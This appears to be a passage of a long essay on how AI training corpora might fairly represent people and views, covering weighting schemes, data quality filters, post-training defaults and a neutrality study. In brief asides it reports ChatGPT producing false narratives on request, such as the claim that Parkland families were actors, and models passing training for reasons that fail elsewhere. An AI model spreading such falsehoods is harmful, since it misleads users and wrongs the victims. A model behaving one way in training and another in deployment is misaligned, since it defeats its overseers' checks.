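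Dahl and Goodin had governments in mind, but other theorists apply the principle to companies and charities. Fung and Gray describe how the Gates Foundation gave some $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell, but infant mortality grew and maternal mortality rose sharply, and some critics think the foundation's high pay drew health workers away from primary care. The people affected had little chance to influence the programme. An AI developer choosing training data is in much the same position as the foundation, since its choices may help or harm millions of people who never elected it and can't remove it.

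Even so, a share of a corpus works poorly as a vote. Most people whose words are in a corpus never knew they were contributing and can't take their words back, whereas voters know roughly what they are voting on and can vote differently next time. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) makes this point about an archive of creative work. Members can withdraw their contributions from the archive, but not from a model that has already trained on them.

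*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might heed the people who rank a model's answers in post-training. These annotators might extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, they might supply evidence, or they might have authority, in which case the developer has a reason to act on their decision because of who they are, even if it thinks them mistaken. Coyne suggests that annotators can have authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has consented to their having it. The writers in a web crawl meet neither condition, so by his standard they have no authority over the developer, and the corpus is only evidence of what people have written.

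A defender can answer that people can have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray also count speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest and, as a weak form, rules that oblige decision makers to review how their decisions affect people. A developer could make sure its corpus contains what affected people have to say, just as a council reads letters of objection before it decides. This seems right, but a council that has to read the letters doesn't have to count them. The principle then gives the shopkeeper a claim to a hearing, and perhaps to direct influence on the developer's decisions, but not to any particular percentage of the text.

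Anyone who still wants a percentage has to say whether it should be equal for everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if rights to take part rest on people's interests, it is not at all obvious that those rights should be equal. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares several rules for weighting votes. Under one, a person's vote counts for more the more a decision affects her, so in a decision about a high street, a trader there would outweigh a motorist who drives through twice a year. Under another, everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they please. The closest equivalent for a corpus would be an equal word allowance that each person could use on any subject. Existing corpora follow neither rule, since people choose their subjects but contribute vastly different numbers of words.

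*Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* defends the principle against the charge that it is unworkable. It limits the principle to essential interests in developing oneself and governing one's own life, and treats it as a claim about who deserves inclusion, leaving the design of institutions for later. On that reading, the developer of a model used in benefit claims would owe more attention to claimants than to the town's cyclists, and could act on that without the seemingly hopeless task of measuring everyone's exact stake in every topic.

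### What contributors can claim

A shopkeeper whose forum post is in the training data helped, very slightly, to build the model. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that people produce data together, in social settings, and that communities should therefore own and manage it collectively. They also make democratic arguments, but this one is based on the work people have done to produce the data.

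According to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), the heads of the major AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the people whose writing gives the models most of their value can currently expect low billions, mostly from a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors. The paper also considers the reply that AI companies give something back, including new mathematics, and compares them to fertiliser companies, whose product raises other people's harvests. But a fertiliser company that took its raw material from the farmers' own fields would still owe them something.

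It is less clear what contributors to the corpus would be owed. A farmer who sells wheat to a bakery gets money but has no say in the bread. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) found that participants wanted the people whose work had trained the models to be paid, and frequently named them as possible rights-holders. Neither payment nor copyright would give those people influence over what a model draws.

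The philosopher Laura Valentini offers a better argument for having a say. Fung and Gray report that she was living in the United Kingdom during the Brexit referendum but couldn't vote because she wasn't a citizen. She thinks she deserved some influence because she helped sustain the country's cooperative arrangements, and people who take part in such arrangements have a right to help decide how they change. The result also affected her greatly, but she doesn't base her claim on that.

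This fits people who knowingly donate text or recordings to a shared project. It fits the shopkeeper less well, because she was hardly cooperating with the company that copied her forum. If anything, the lack of cooperation strengthens her claim to payment or an apology.

Measuring people's shares by contribution also gives odd results, because it would entitle them to influence in proportion to how much they publish. A raw web crawl already gives them roughly that, so a developer who accepted the argument in this form would have little to correct. Mushkani and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the data as a joint product. This gives the community a claim to govern the whole corpus, for example through a data trust that sets terms for its use, without giving any individual a claim to part of it.

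The argument from contribution leads to control over data, which some communities would use to keep their writing out of the corpus. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the movement for Indigenous data sovereignty to argue that a fully open corpus can still violate a people's collective authority, and that a commons can legitimately restrict what others take from it.

### The words for an experience

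In 2013 the city council of Flint, Michigan, decided to take the city's water from a polluted river. Residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but officials dismissed them until academics found alarming levels of lead. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the case to introduce what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which listeners give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice about who the speaker is.

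Fricker's other kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or get others to understand it, because society has no shared concept for it. *Equity Bias* (2026) repeats her best-known example, in which women in the 1960s had no term for the sexual harassment they faced at work, so other people dismissed or misunderstood what they described. Fricker argues that both kinds of injustice harm everyone, since listeners lose knowledge they could have used. Flint's officials, for example, would have learned about the water sooner if they had believed the residents who drank it.

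A model can make either kind worse. Kay and colleagues argue that it may repeat prejudiced accounts from its training data to a huge audience, and that users may believe it over the people it misdescribes. They cite a test in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 about airstrikes in different languages. For an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, the model gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, the language of many Kurds. For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew. The model is several generations old, but someone who asks in only one language could not notice such a gap in any model.

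One example of missing concepts is a slideshow, discussed by a blogger, of group selfies from history made with the image generator Midjourney. Native Americans, Japanese feudal warriors and Aztecs all grinned like modern Americans. The tool had applied the most common pattern for selfies to people who posed differently, or who had no reason to smile beside a conquistador. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) lists a related harm, which Mollema calls "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which a system suppresses the conceptual differences between cultures.

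A group that has little text online, such as collectors of rare beer mats, hasn't necessarily been wronged. Its claim to more of the corpus is stronger where exclusion caused the gap, as when a blocklist flags mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of others. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) goes further and treats any mismatch between a language's everyday vitality and its digital presence as a direct source of hermeneutical injustice. That seems too broad, since some communities prefer to keep their language offline, but it describes many others well enough.

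A model that has read a few thousand varied accounts of sexual harassment can also learn what the term means, whatever fraction of the corpus they make up. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026) describes how members of a Reddit forum for bisexual people developed their own language, jokes and memes because mainstream discussion included so little about them. The paper distinguishes three kinds of exclusion: from forming concepts, from getting access to them and from applying them. Adding the forum to a corpus gives a model access to the forum's vocabulary. But a woman who describes her manager's behaviour and doesn't know the word "harassment" needs the model to supply the word without being asked, and developers can only find out whether it does by testing the finished model.

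Kay and colleagues attribute a model's gaps to the limits of current technology. They argue that people can correct misunderstandings through dialogue, education and cultural exchange, while today's models lack the bodily and cultural knowledge that people gain from living. They still propose using generative AI to help produce the missing concepts. The technology's limits probably matter more for concepts that nobody has yet put into words than for those already explained in writing, since a model can learn from writing how people use a term. In the 1960s, even a corpus of every document in the world would have contained very little that named what those women knew.

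### Better judgement from more views

John Stuart Mill wanted democracy to be a "Congress of Opinions". *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) places him with John Dewey and Karl Popper in a tradition that values democracy for the quality of its decisions. If critics can attack a policy from many directions, both before and after it is adopted, the public finds mistakes sooner.

For this purpose, every line of criticism has to be present, regardless of how many people support it. Dryzek and Niemeyer think that representing views in proportion to their support can even do harm. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on group polarisation, in which discussion tends to push a group, such as a jury, further in the direction most of its members already lean. A few articulate opponents at the start can check this. Even an opponent who doesn't believe what he is saying may be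 useful, which was presumably why the Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints.

Other epistemic democrats do care about numbers, because of Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each person has a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, independently of everyone else. The majority in a group of three is then right 65 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. Coyne mentions this kind of reasoning as a possible defence of taking the majority answer from annotators on factual questions.

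The theorem depends on each person being more likely to be right than wrong, and on people judging independently. If each person is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time. And if a hundred web pages repeat one newspaper report, they amount to only one judgement. The theorem is therefore a reason to count people instead of pages on questions where many people have evidence of their own, such as whether the buses run late, but not a reason to trust the crowd on a subject that most people know only from each other.

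A corpus may also not work like a debate. In a debate, somebody answers a bad argument, but a model trained on a bad argument and its refutation learns to predict both, and training doesn't require it to favor the better one. The benefit Mill had in mind would have to come later, when people use the model to find arguments for their own debates. If the councillor asks for the best objections to closing the street, the assistant can mention deliveries, provided its training data included that objection.

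This supports keeping a good statement of every serious view, so that a model can voice it on request, but it doesn't follow that the model should give every view equal time in its answers. Dryzek and Niemeyer quote Jane Mansbridge, another democratic theorist, who expects good deliberation to weed out the least informed positions.

### People or ideas?

The shopkeeper's claims, as someone a model affects and as a contributor, belong to her as a person. But the concepts Fricker writes about and the objections Mill wanted are ideas, which can be present even when the people who hold them are not. Should a corpus represent people, ideas or both?

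Proportional representation is the familiar way to represent people fairly, giving a party with 30 percent of the votes about 30 percent of the seats. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a way to represent ideas, which they call discursive representation. A discourse, in their sense, is a set of concepts and assumptions through which people make sense of a subject. It includes a picture of what exists, who can act, what motivates people and how they relate to one another, and usually some favourite metaphors. For example, in one discourse about the high street, customers and delivery vans matter and the council is the chief danger, while in another, traffic is the danger and the street belongs to children on bicycles. Dryzek and Niemeyer would give each relevant discourse a capable spokesperson in a small assembly, however many followers it has.

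They have a moral reason as well as a practical one. Most people take part in several discourses but have to choose between them when they vote. They give the example of a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for its rival because he fears losing his job to budget cuts, so his vote records only the fear. The shopkeeper could be in the same position if her daughter cycled to school along the high street. A count of people would record her only as a no, but a survey of discourses would show that she belongs to both camps.

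Q methodology is the procedure Dryzek and Niemeyer describe in most detail for drawing up the list of discourses. Researchers collect several hundred statements about an issue from sources such as discussion groups, letters pages and talk radio, and select between 35 and 60 of them. Participants sort these from "most agree" to "most disagree". Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find a small number of typical patterns, and score how closely each person matches each pattern. A study of Russian politics in the late 1990s found three patterns: continued support for democracy despite its failures, grief over the loss of the Soviet Union, and a desire for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The best match for the first was a public relations manager. A student and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics tied as the best match for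 the third.

A developer could borrow the method to check whether its corpus contains a competent statement of each discourse on an important subject. Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that the method seems to let social scientists decide what a political process should decide. They suggest that researchers could use only statements from ordinary political language, ask participants whether the summaries describe them, and let citizens choose the statements. These remedies are practical for one issue in one town, but a corpus covers millions of subjects. A developer would probably have a model list the discourses, and the lists would omit any views the model failed to recognise.

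Representing an idea can also leave out the people it is about. Dryzek and Niemeyer begin with the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans although they hadn't asked him to. They think he is better understood as representing a discourse that casts Africans as victims with claims on the conscience of the wealthy, and that may be only weakly present in Africa itself. A corpus could include well-written examples of that discourse but hardly any writing by Africans.

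### A hundred people and three views

The choice between people and ideas greatly changes the numbers. Imagine a town of 100 people. Sixty hold view A, that the high street should close to cars. Thirty hold view B, that it should stay open. Ten hold view C, that it should close on market days only. The A people write one document each, the B people are angry and write five each, and the C people write two in total.

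That makes 60 documents for A, 150 for B and 2 for C, or 212 in all. A developer could weight them in at least three ways.

| What counts equally | A | B | C | Weight of a C document relative to a B document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each document | 28.3% | 70.8% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Each person | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25 |
| Each view | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 75 |

If nobody intervenes, fewer than a third of the townspeople supply more than two thirds of the text, and an ideal base model will predict their answer 71 percent of the time. Prolific people had this advantage before computers. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite an experiment in which a message's weight in a group depended more on how often people heard it than on how many people said it.

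To match the population, the developer gives each document a weight equal to the number of people who hold its view divided by the number of documents that express it. The weights are 60/60 = 1 for A, 30/150 = 0.2 for B and 10/2 = 5 for C, so a document for C counts 25 times as much as one for B. To give the three views equal space, the developer instead weights each document by 1 divided by the number of documents that express its view. A document for C then counts 150/2 = 75 times as much as one for B.

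Both corrections require repeating C's two documents many times. If the corpus stays at 212 documents, each of the two has to appear about 11 times to match the population, or about 35 times to give the views equal space. In the Olmo 3 team's illustration, even the best pages appeared only seven times. A model trained on 11 or 35 copies of each document may learn their wording better than it learns the view. The developer could match the population without repetition by discarding text, but only 20 of the 212 documents would remain (12 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C).

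Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for estimating how much unequal weights reduce the information in a sample. They square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the number of equally weighted documents that would be about as informative. By this rule, the 212 documents are equivalent to about 86 when each person counts equally, and to about 17 when each view does.

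Two documents may also misrepresent the ten people they stand for. Suppose five of the ten hold view C because they run market stalls, and the other five because they can't walk far and need a car on ordinary days. If two of the ten, picked at random, wrote one document each, there is a 44 percent chance that both gave the same reason. Extra weight would then make one group's reason much more prominent and leave out the other's. Extra weight also magnifies mistakes. If one of the two writers gets the market day wrong, that document makes up half a percent of the raw text, 5 percent when each person counts equally, and 17 percent when each view does.

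The best remedy is to ask the other eight, which would take an afternoon in one town but isn't feasible for every subject in a corpus. A cheaper one is to have a model write more documents in favour of C. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews sixteen proposals for using language models in place of human participants in research and development. Ten were broadly in favour and only one was critical. The stated advantages included speed, low cost (thirty times cheaper than paying people on a standard online platform, by one estimate) and, in several proposals, more diverse data. Agnew and colleagues object that a simulated participant has no interests to represent and gains no influence, and that researchers lose the understanding that comes from dealing with real people. In the town, a model could base its new documents only on the two it had and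 on what everyone else had written about the C people, so the developer would meet its quota for C with text that partly reflected what A and B thought of them.

One could also leave the corpus alone and correct for it later. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) advises policymakers to work out whom a model is likely to under-represent and to bring in information about them from other sources. This is much easier for the councillor's briefing than reweighting a corpus, but it works only if the councillor suspects that the C people exist.

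Another weakness of giving each view equal space is that the result depends on how the developer divides the views. If A's supporters split over whether buses should be exempt, and the developer counts the two camps separately, each of the four views gets 25 percent of the text and A's supporters now have half. Counting people avoids this problem, since sixty people are still sixty however the developer groups them. But the developer must then survey what people think, including those who never write, and decide whether the drivers from the next town belong to the population.

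Counting people is the natural choice if the model's job is to report what the town thinks. To find objections to a plan or understand what a neighbour means, the model needs enough independent documents for each view to state it well. Beyond that point, proportions matter much less. Meeting this minimum would satisfy most of the demands of the arguments from epistemic injustice and from better judgement. It would help C most, and the developer would have to collect new documents to reach it, because copies of the old ones are not independent.

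### Children, the dead and other hard cases

If the ten C people had written nothing, no weight could have helped them, because any multiple of zero is zero. Many adults are in this position. They may speak a language that people rarely write, or they may never post anything. A survey can count them and a recorded interview can capture their reasons, if they agree to it, but reweighting existing text can't do either.

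Children will live with AI systems for longer than anyone, and they publish little. Adults write about them constantly.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes delegates, who say what the people they represent would say, from trustees, who act on their own judgement of what is best. Anyone who speaks for children can act as either. Parents and teachers can be trustees for a toddler, who has no opinion about the high street, but a fourteen-year-old has opinions and knows better than her parents which crossings frighten her. Text by adults is a poor substitute for asking her, and it is hard to tell from a corpus whether an adult was reporting a child's opinion or replacing it.

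Any corpus that contains old books includes the views of many people who have died. If the people affected by a decision should have a say in it, the dead have a weak claim, because it is hard to see how a model could affect them now. Their writing is still informative. But few people in 1850 could publish, and *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) warns that training on historical corpora can reproduce the exclusions of the time. It seems reasonable to keep old texts as a source of information, but not to count the dead when deciding how much of the corpus each group should have, and to remember whose views were never published.

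Future people can't write anything yet. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* argues against the usual view that we can affect people who will live several generations from now, and infers that leaving them out of present decisions doesn't breach the all-affected principle. A familiar argument for a claim like his is that large choices also change who gets born, so the people who live with the results would not otherwise have existed. Many philosophers deny that this would free us of duties to them. Either way, any text written on behalf of the people of 2200 comes from people alive today, who disagree about what their descendants will want, so a developer should count it as the view of its authors.

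Coyne distinguishes evidence about a fact from evidence about what a community believes, which makes false views easier to handle. An essay claiming that the moon landings were staged is good evidence of what some people think, but bad evidence about the landings themselves. A developer has reason to keep a few such essays so that a model can recognise the theory and explain why people believe it. But a right to a fair share of the corpus does not require the model to present the theory in proportion to its number of believers when someone asks who first walked on the moon.

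Some falsehoods also harm particular people. In a January 2023 test that Kay and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT complied with 80 of 100 requests to produce known false narratives. One was that the families of Parkland school shooting victims were actors. That claim attacks the families' credibility as witnesses to their own loss, so the argument from epistemic injustice gives a reason to keep it from spreading, however many people believe it.

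Hateful views cause the most trouble for proportional shares. If the sixty A people despised the ten C people and wrote about it, a corpus that matched the town would include that contempt. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) compares AI with a problem in American constitutional law. In a footnote to a 1938 case, the Supreme Court suggested that judges should look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", since the ordinary political process may fail to protect them. Katyal argues that AI systems trained on unrepresentative data carry a similar risk of majority control, and proposes a form of judicial or quasi-judicial review for them. Review would be just as necessary if the data were perfectly representative, because the C people would still be only ten in a hundred. According to Fung and Gray, the political theorist Anna Stilz makes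 a related objection to the all-affected principle, which is that the Navajo can have a full say in American politics and still lack the votes to defend their interests.

A developer can therefore accept that opponents of immigration, for example, deserve a good statement of their case, but exclude threats against immigrants from it. Dryzek and Niemeyer expect representatives of a discourse to meet similar standards, such as avoiding coercion and connecting their own interests to general principles. Applying these standards takes judgement, and people will dispute the results, so it matters who applies them.

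### Inclusion without power

People can have a fair share of the data and still benefit very little from it. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine a Vietnamese activist named Thuy who wants the world to see her culture accurately. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts, which improves its image generator. The company then puts the generator behind a paywall, so her neighbours have to pay for something that would not exist without her work. Textbook publishers generate accurate pictures of Vietnam and stop paying Vietnamese people for advice. Other users make convincing fakes. Millions may see better pictures of Vietnamese life, but Dalal and colleagues doubt that this will lead to political power unless many other conditions are met.

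They present the story as speculation informed by their own work with communities, and they don't oppose taking part. Some of the story has already happened with text. Mushkani and colleagues report that outsiders repackaged parts of a volunteer effort on machine translation for African languages as commercial assets.

They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to contribute but keeps every decision for itself. They judge how much power people really have using a ladder that Sherry Arnstein drew up for town planning in 1969. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom, through informing and consultation, to citizen control at the top. They think ordinary AI development reaches informing or consultation at best. Someone whose forum post ended up in a crawl without her knowledge is below even the informing rung.

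If a developer reweighted its corpus to match the census, the shopkeeper would have no more say than before. The developer could still advertise a model that represents everyone, and if she complained about the councillor's briefing, the company could tell her that people like her were already in the data.

Mushkani and colleagues describe WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations that received donated food worked together on the rule for deciding who got what. In a test on past data, their algorithm sent more food to organisations in poor areas with little access to food than human allocators had, and participants said they understood and trusted the decisions better. These people had influence because they helped to write the rule. They were also few enough to consult, and they had one decision to make, which was how to distribute the food.

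## The case against balancing the corpus

A developer could accept that models affect everyone and still decline to balance the corpus by how many people hold each view. It might think that a model should learn from the best text available, and that the number of people who agree with a page is a poor measure of its quality. Or it might think that the corpus is the wrong place to decide which views a model favours, because developers can decide that later and in public. A developer with the first view would discard most of the web, while one with the second would keep as much of it as possible.

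### Accuracy and expertise

A model shouldn't deny the moon landings in proportion to the number of people who doubt them, and its practical advice shouldn't reflect popular mistakes either. If 30 percent of the people in a town believe that antibiotics cure colds, even they would rather have advice that helps them get well than advice that repeats their mistake.

Giving every view equal space can be worse. Journalists use the term false balance for a report that gives two sides equal space when nearly all the evidence supports one of them. Someone who watches one doctor debate one sceptic may well conclude that doctors are split. In the town, equal weighting gave a view with ten supporters a third of the text about the high street. That may be harmless for a question about market days, but a corpus that did the same for vaccine safety would train the model to describe a dispute that hardly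 exists among people who have studied the subject.

Experts also know things that no number of lay opinions can replace. If closing the high street would send lorries over an old bridge, one structural engineer's report is better evidence about the bridge's safety than a thousand posts by drivers who have crossed it safely, since none of them has evidence about heavier traffic. A developer who selects for accuracy would keep the report, perhaps include it more than once, and not worry much about the posts.

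But the engineer has no special authority on whether a quieter street is worth longer deliveries. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the rules OpenAI publishes for its models, makes a similar distinction. The reader thinks institutions present both sides to avoid looking biased, and calls this inadequate when the stakes are high. The reader would prefer to make AI systems acutely aware of the difference between facts and values. On this view, selecting for accuracy is right for the factual part of a dispute but doesn't settle the part about values.

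The two parts are hard to separate in practice. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspect that most disputes of fact are really about which sources to believe and how to interpret them. In Flint, for example, a filter that ranked sources by official standing would have kept the city's assurances about the water and dropped the residents' complaints, which were correct.

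### Skill and good conduct

In their publications, developers usually say they filter text to make a more capable model, and they seldom claim to filter for truth. For example, the FineWeb-Edu team had a language model grade a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching at school. The team then trained a classifier that needed less computing power to imitate the grades, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. Models trained on those pages did better on exam-style tests. The Olmo 3 team chose its blend of topics for a similar reason.

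The case against balancing the corpus is a good one if people mostly want help with software, homework and letters. A training budget is finite, so including a ten-thousandth post about immigration means leaving out something else, perhaps a chemistry textbook. It would be odd to accept a worse chemistry tutor in order to balance the views in the immigration posts.

Others would select text based on the conduct it describes. Silverbook tried this from outside the AI companies, with novels about well-behaved AI. Marks, Lindsey and Olah recommend it to developers because they think stories and articles about AI help form the assistant's character. Researchers have since tried it in pretraining, with some success. This proposal doesn't depend on how many authors prefer stories in which the machine turns on its makers. If such stories make a model more likely to misbehave, their popularity is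 a reason to counteract them.

### Somebody has to judge

Someone has to choose and apply each of these standards, and their values affect what is kept. For FineWeb-Edu, people chose usefulness in a classroom. The shopkeeper's account of what she took on the Saturday of the trial closure would probably score badly because it is local, personal and no help to a ten-year-old, yet it could be the only evidence of its kind. Nobody intended to penalise shopkeepers, and we would need measurements to know how much such filters change whose views remain.

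Good conduct is harder to judge than usefulness, since the admirable AI in one story does whatever its owner says and in another refuses an unjust order. Much of the text about dangerous AI also comes from people who believe AI is dangerous. If a developer deleted that text, the model would learn less about their reasons, and its training data would exclude the people most critical of the industry. Adding examples of good AI conduct instead would keep the critics' writing but still reduce its share of the data.

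People who favour selection can fairly reply that every corpus reflects somebody's judgement. A raw crawl favours people with time to post, and a corpus balanced to match the census favours whichever characteristics the census records. No developer can avoid choosing, so the objection doesn't show that choosing for quality is a mistake. It does give developers a reason to publish their standards and to check, after filtering, that the corpus still contains a competent statement of each serious view. This check would reduce quality only slightly, since it requires enough good documents for each view but no particular proportions.

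### Setting the defaults afterwards

The second developer would rather not make these judgements about documents. It wants to train a model on nearly everything, including views the developer finds repellent, so that the model can explain them. It then uses post-training to set how the model responds when a user hasn't asked for a particular side. Alexander expects companies to override the corpus on sensitive subjects anyway. Supporters of this position think companies should, provided they write down what they are doing.

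Opponents' best argument is that people can read a rule in plain English, while almost nobody can look at the settings of a quality classifier and say how they will affect opinions about immigration. A rule is also cheaper to change, because developers can repeat some of the later training without repeating pretraining.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is one way to turn a rule into behaviour. The model drafts an answer, compares it with a written principle and rewrites it, and developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits the principle, and these choices replace some of the human rankings in preference optimisation.

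The first version of the Model Spec, the document that sets out OpenAI's rules, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains why this apparently neutral rule can't work. A developer could train a model until conversations with it had no effect on how people meant to vote, but the model would then have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change somebody's mind. People sometimes should change their minds, and this training would penalise every change, whether the reasons for it were good or bad.

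By the next major version, OpenAI was instead telling its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to be objective by default. Anyone could see this change by comparing the two documents, but outsiders can rarely compare versions of a training corpus.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers can't override a small set of hard rules, most of them about serious harm. Every other rule is a default. A model may adjust its tone by guessing what a user would like, but it should depart from objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to. OpenAI kept this arrangement when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model may take a particular perspective on request but should not infer such a request from what it thinks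 people want to hear. So if the shopkeeper mentions her shop and asks whether the street should close, the model should answer her as even-handedly as it would a cyclist, but if she asks for a speech against the closure, it should write one.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets similar defaults. On political questions, Claude should give balanced information, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally keep its own opinions to itself. Anthropic adds that this doesn't excuse false balance where the evidence is clear. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, sees a difference in kind in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* between OpenAI's document, which consists of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's, which emphasises character and virtue. Outsiders can probably check more easily whether a model followed a rule than whether it has a good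 character. But rules need interpretation too, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Models also don't always follow their published rules. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec because training lags behind the document, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every situation. It adds that a model can produce the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. The company has published test scenarios to track the gap. A similar gap would exist between the text developers chose for a corpus and what the model learned from it, but developers usually publish no statement of intent to compare the model with.

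### One question answered three ways

A company that wants its model to treat disagreement fairly still has to decide how the model should handle it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* takes up the three goals from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and illustrates them with a question about car-free streets. In the earlier example of the town, 60 people want the high street closed to cars, 30 want it open and 10 want it closed on market days only. Suppose someone asks a model whether the street should close.

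Under the goal called Overton pluralism, the model shows the range of reasonable views. It would give the main reasons people offer for closing the street, for leaving it open and for market days. It needn't mention the numbers 60, 30 and 10. Researchers would test the answer by checking whether it included the views that people in the town hold or think defensible.

Under steerable pluralism, the model adapts to a view the user specifies. If the shopkeeper asks for an answer from the standpoint of a trader who relies on morning deliveries, the model argues from that standpoint throughout. As before, the answer passes the test if such traders would recognise it as their own case.

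Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the shares in a population. Asked by 100 people, it would recommend closing the street to 60 of them, leaving it open to 30 and market days to 10. In symbols, the goal is

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group that the model should match. The left side is how often the model gives the answer, and the right side is how often people in the group do. This is the right goal for someone who uses a model to predict a survey. For an assistant it would be strange, since two neighbours could ask the same question on the same day and get opposite advice by chance.

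The choice of group matters as well. The survey gives an example of two groups of equal size, one in which 80 percent of people prefer an option and one in which 20 percent do. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still match the overall figure of 50 percent, but it would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A developer who promised only to match national opinion could therefore misrepresent both the young and the old without the model's overall score showing it.

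OpenAI's defaults roughly match the first goal when the user hasn't specified a side and the second when she has. Researchers have paid less attention to the first goal. Of the 29 works that met its criteria, the survey lists four that tested coverage of a range of views. All four tested it for a population as a whole rather than for particular countries or subgroups.

### Neutrality as balanced approval

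Even a developer who wants to cover the range of views has to choose among thousands of possible answers that do so. Stray proposes letting people on each side decide, an approach he calls maximum equal approval. He and his colleagues tested it on a large scale.

The definition starts with every answer a model could give to a question and how strongly each side approves of it. It first excludes any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, it selects the one on which the two sides' approval is closest. The first step rules out answers that are equally unpopular with everybody, such as most refusals, and the second rules out propaganda.

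The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones, and collected eight answers to each prompt. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, which newer models have since surpassed. The researchers told GPT to write the other three as an argument for one side, an argument for the other, and an answer that gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

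They recruited 7,434 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform. Each stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Strong approval counted as 1, approval as 0.75, a neutral rating as 0.5 and strong disapproval as 0. These are the averages over all 20 issues:

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
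|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People on each side rated the two-paragraph answer only about 0.06 lower than an answer that argued their own case. It was the most neutral of the eight answers on 60 percent of the issues, and no other answer was the most neutral on more than 15 percent. Grok's default answer was just as even, but it fails the first part of the definition because both sides preferred the two-paragraph answer. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

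That is encouraging for anyone who wants to set defaults after pretraining. A simple instruction produced answers that people on opposing sides could accept, even though the corpus wasn't rebalanced. But the average score of 0.69 falls a little short of "agree", and approving of one answer in a paid survey is very different from trusting an assistant for years.

On some issues, people objected to including the other side at all. When they got a balanced answer instead of one that agreed with them, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 points on moving police funding to social services. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Participants rarely disliked the balanced answers, but those who did were more likely to complain of false balance than those who disliked the default answers.

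On average, participants rated an answer that argued only their own side almost exactly as fair as one that gave both sides. They apparently don't notice when the opposing case is missing, which is a good reason to ask their opponents to rate the answers too.

The study deliberately left out questions of fact. It asked about carbon taxes, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues expect the method to also encourage accuracy, because people will mark down misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave testing this to future work, so the antibiotics problem remains for now. If enough patients wanted to hear that antibiotics cure colds, their approval would be a poor guide to what the model should tell them.

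### Which positions earn a place

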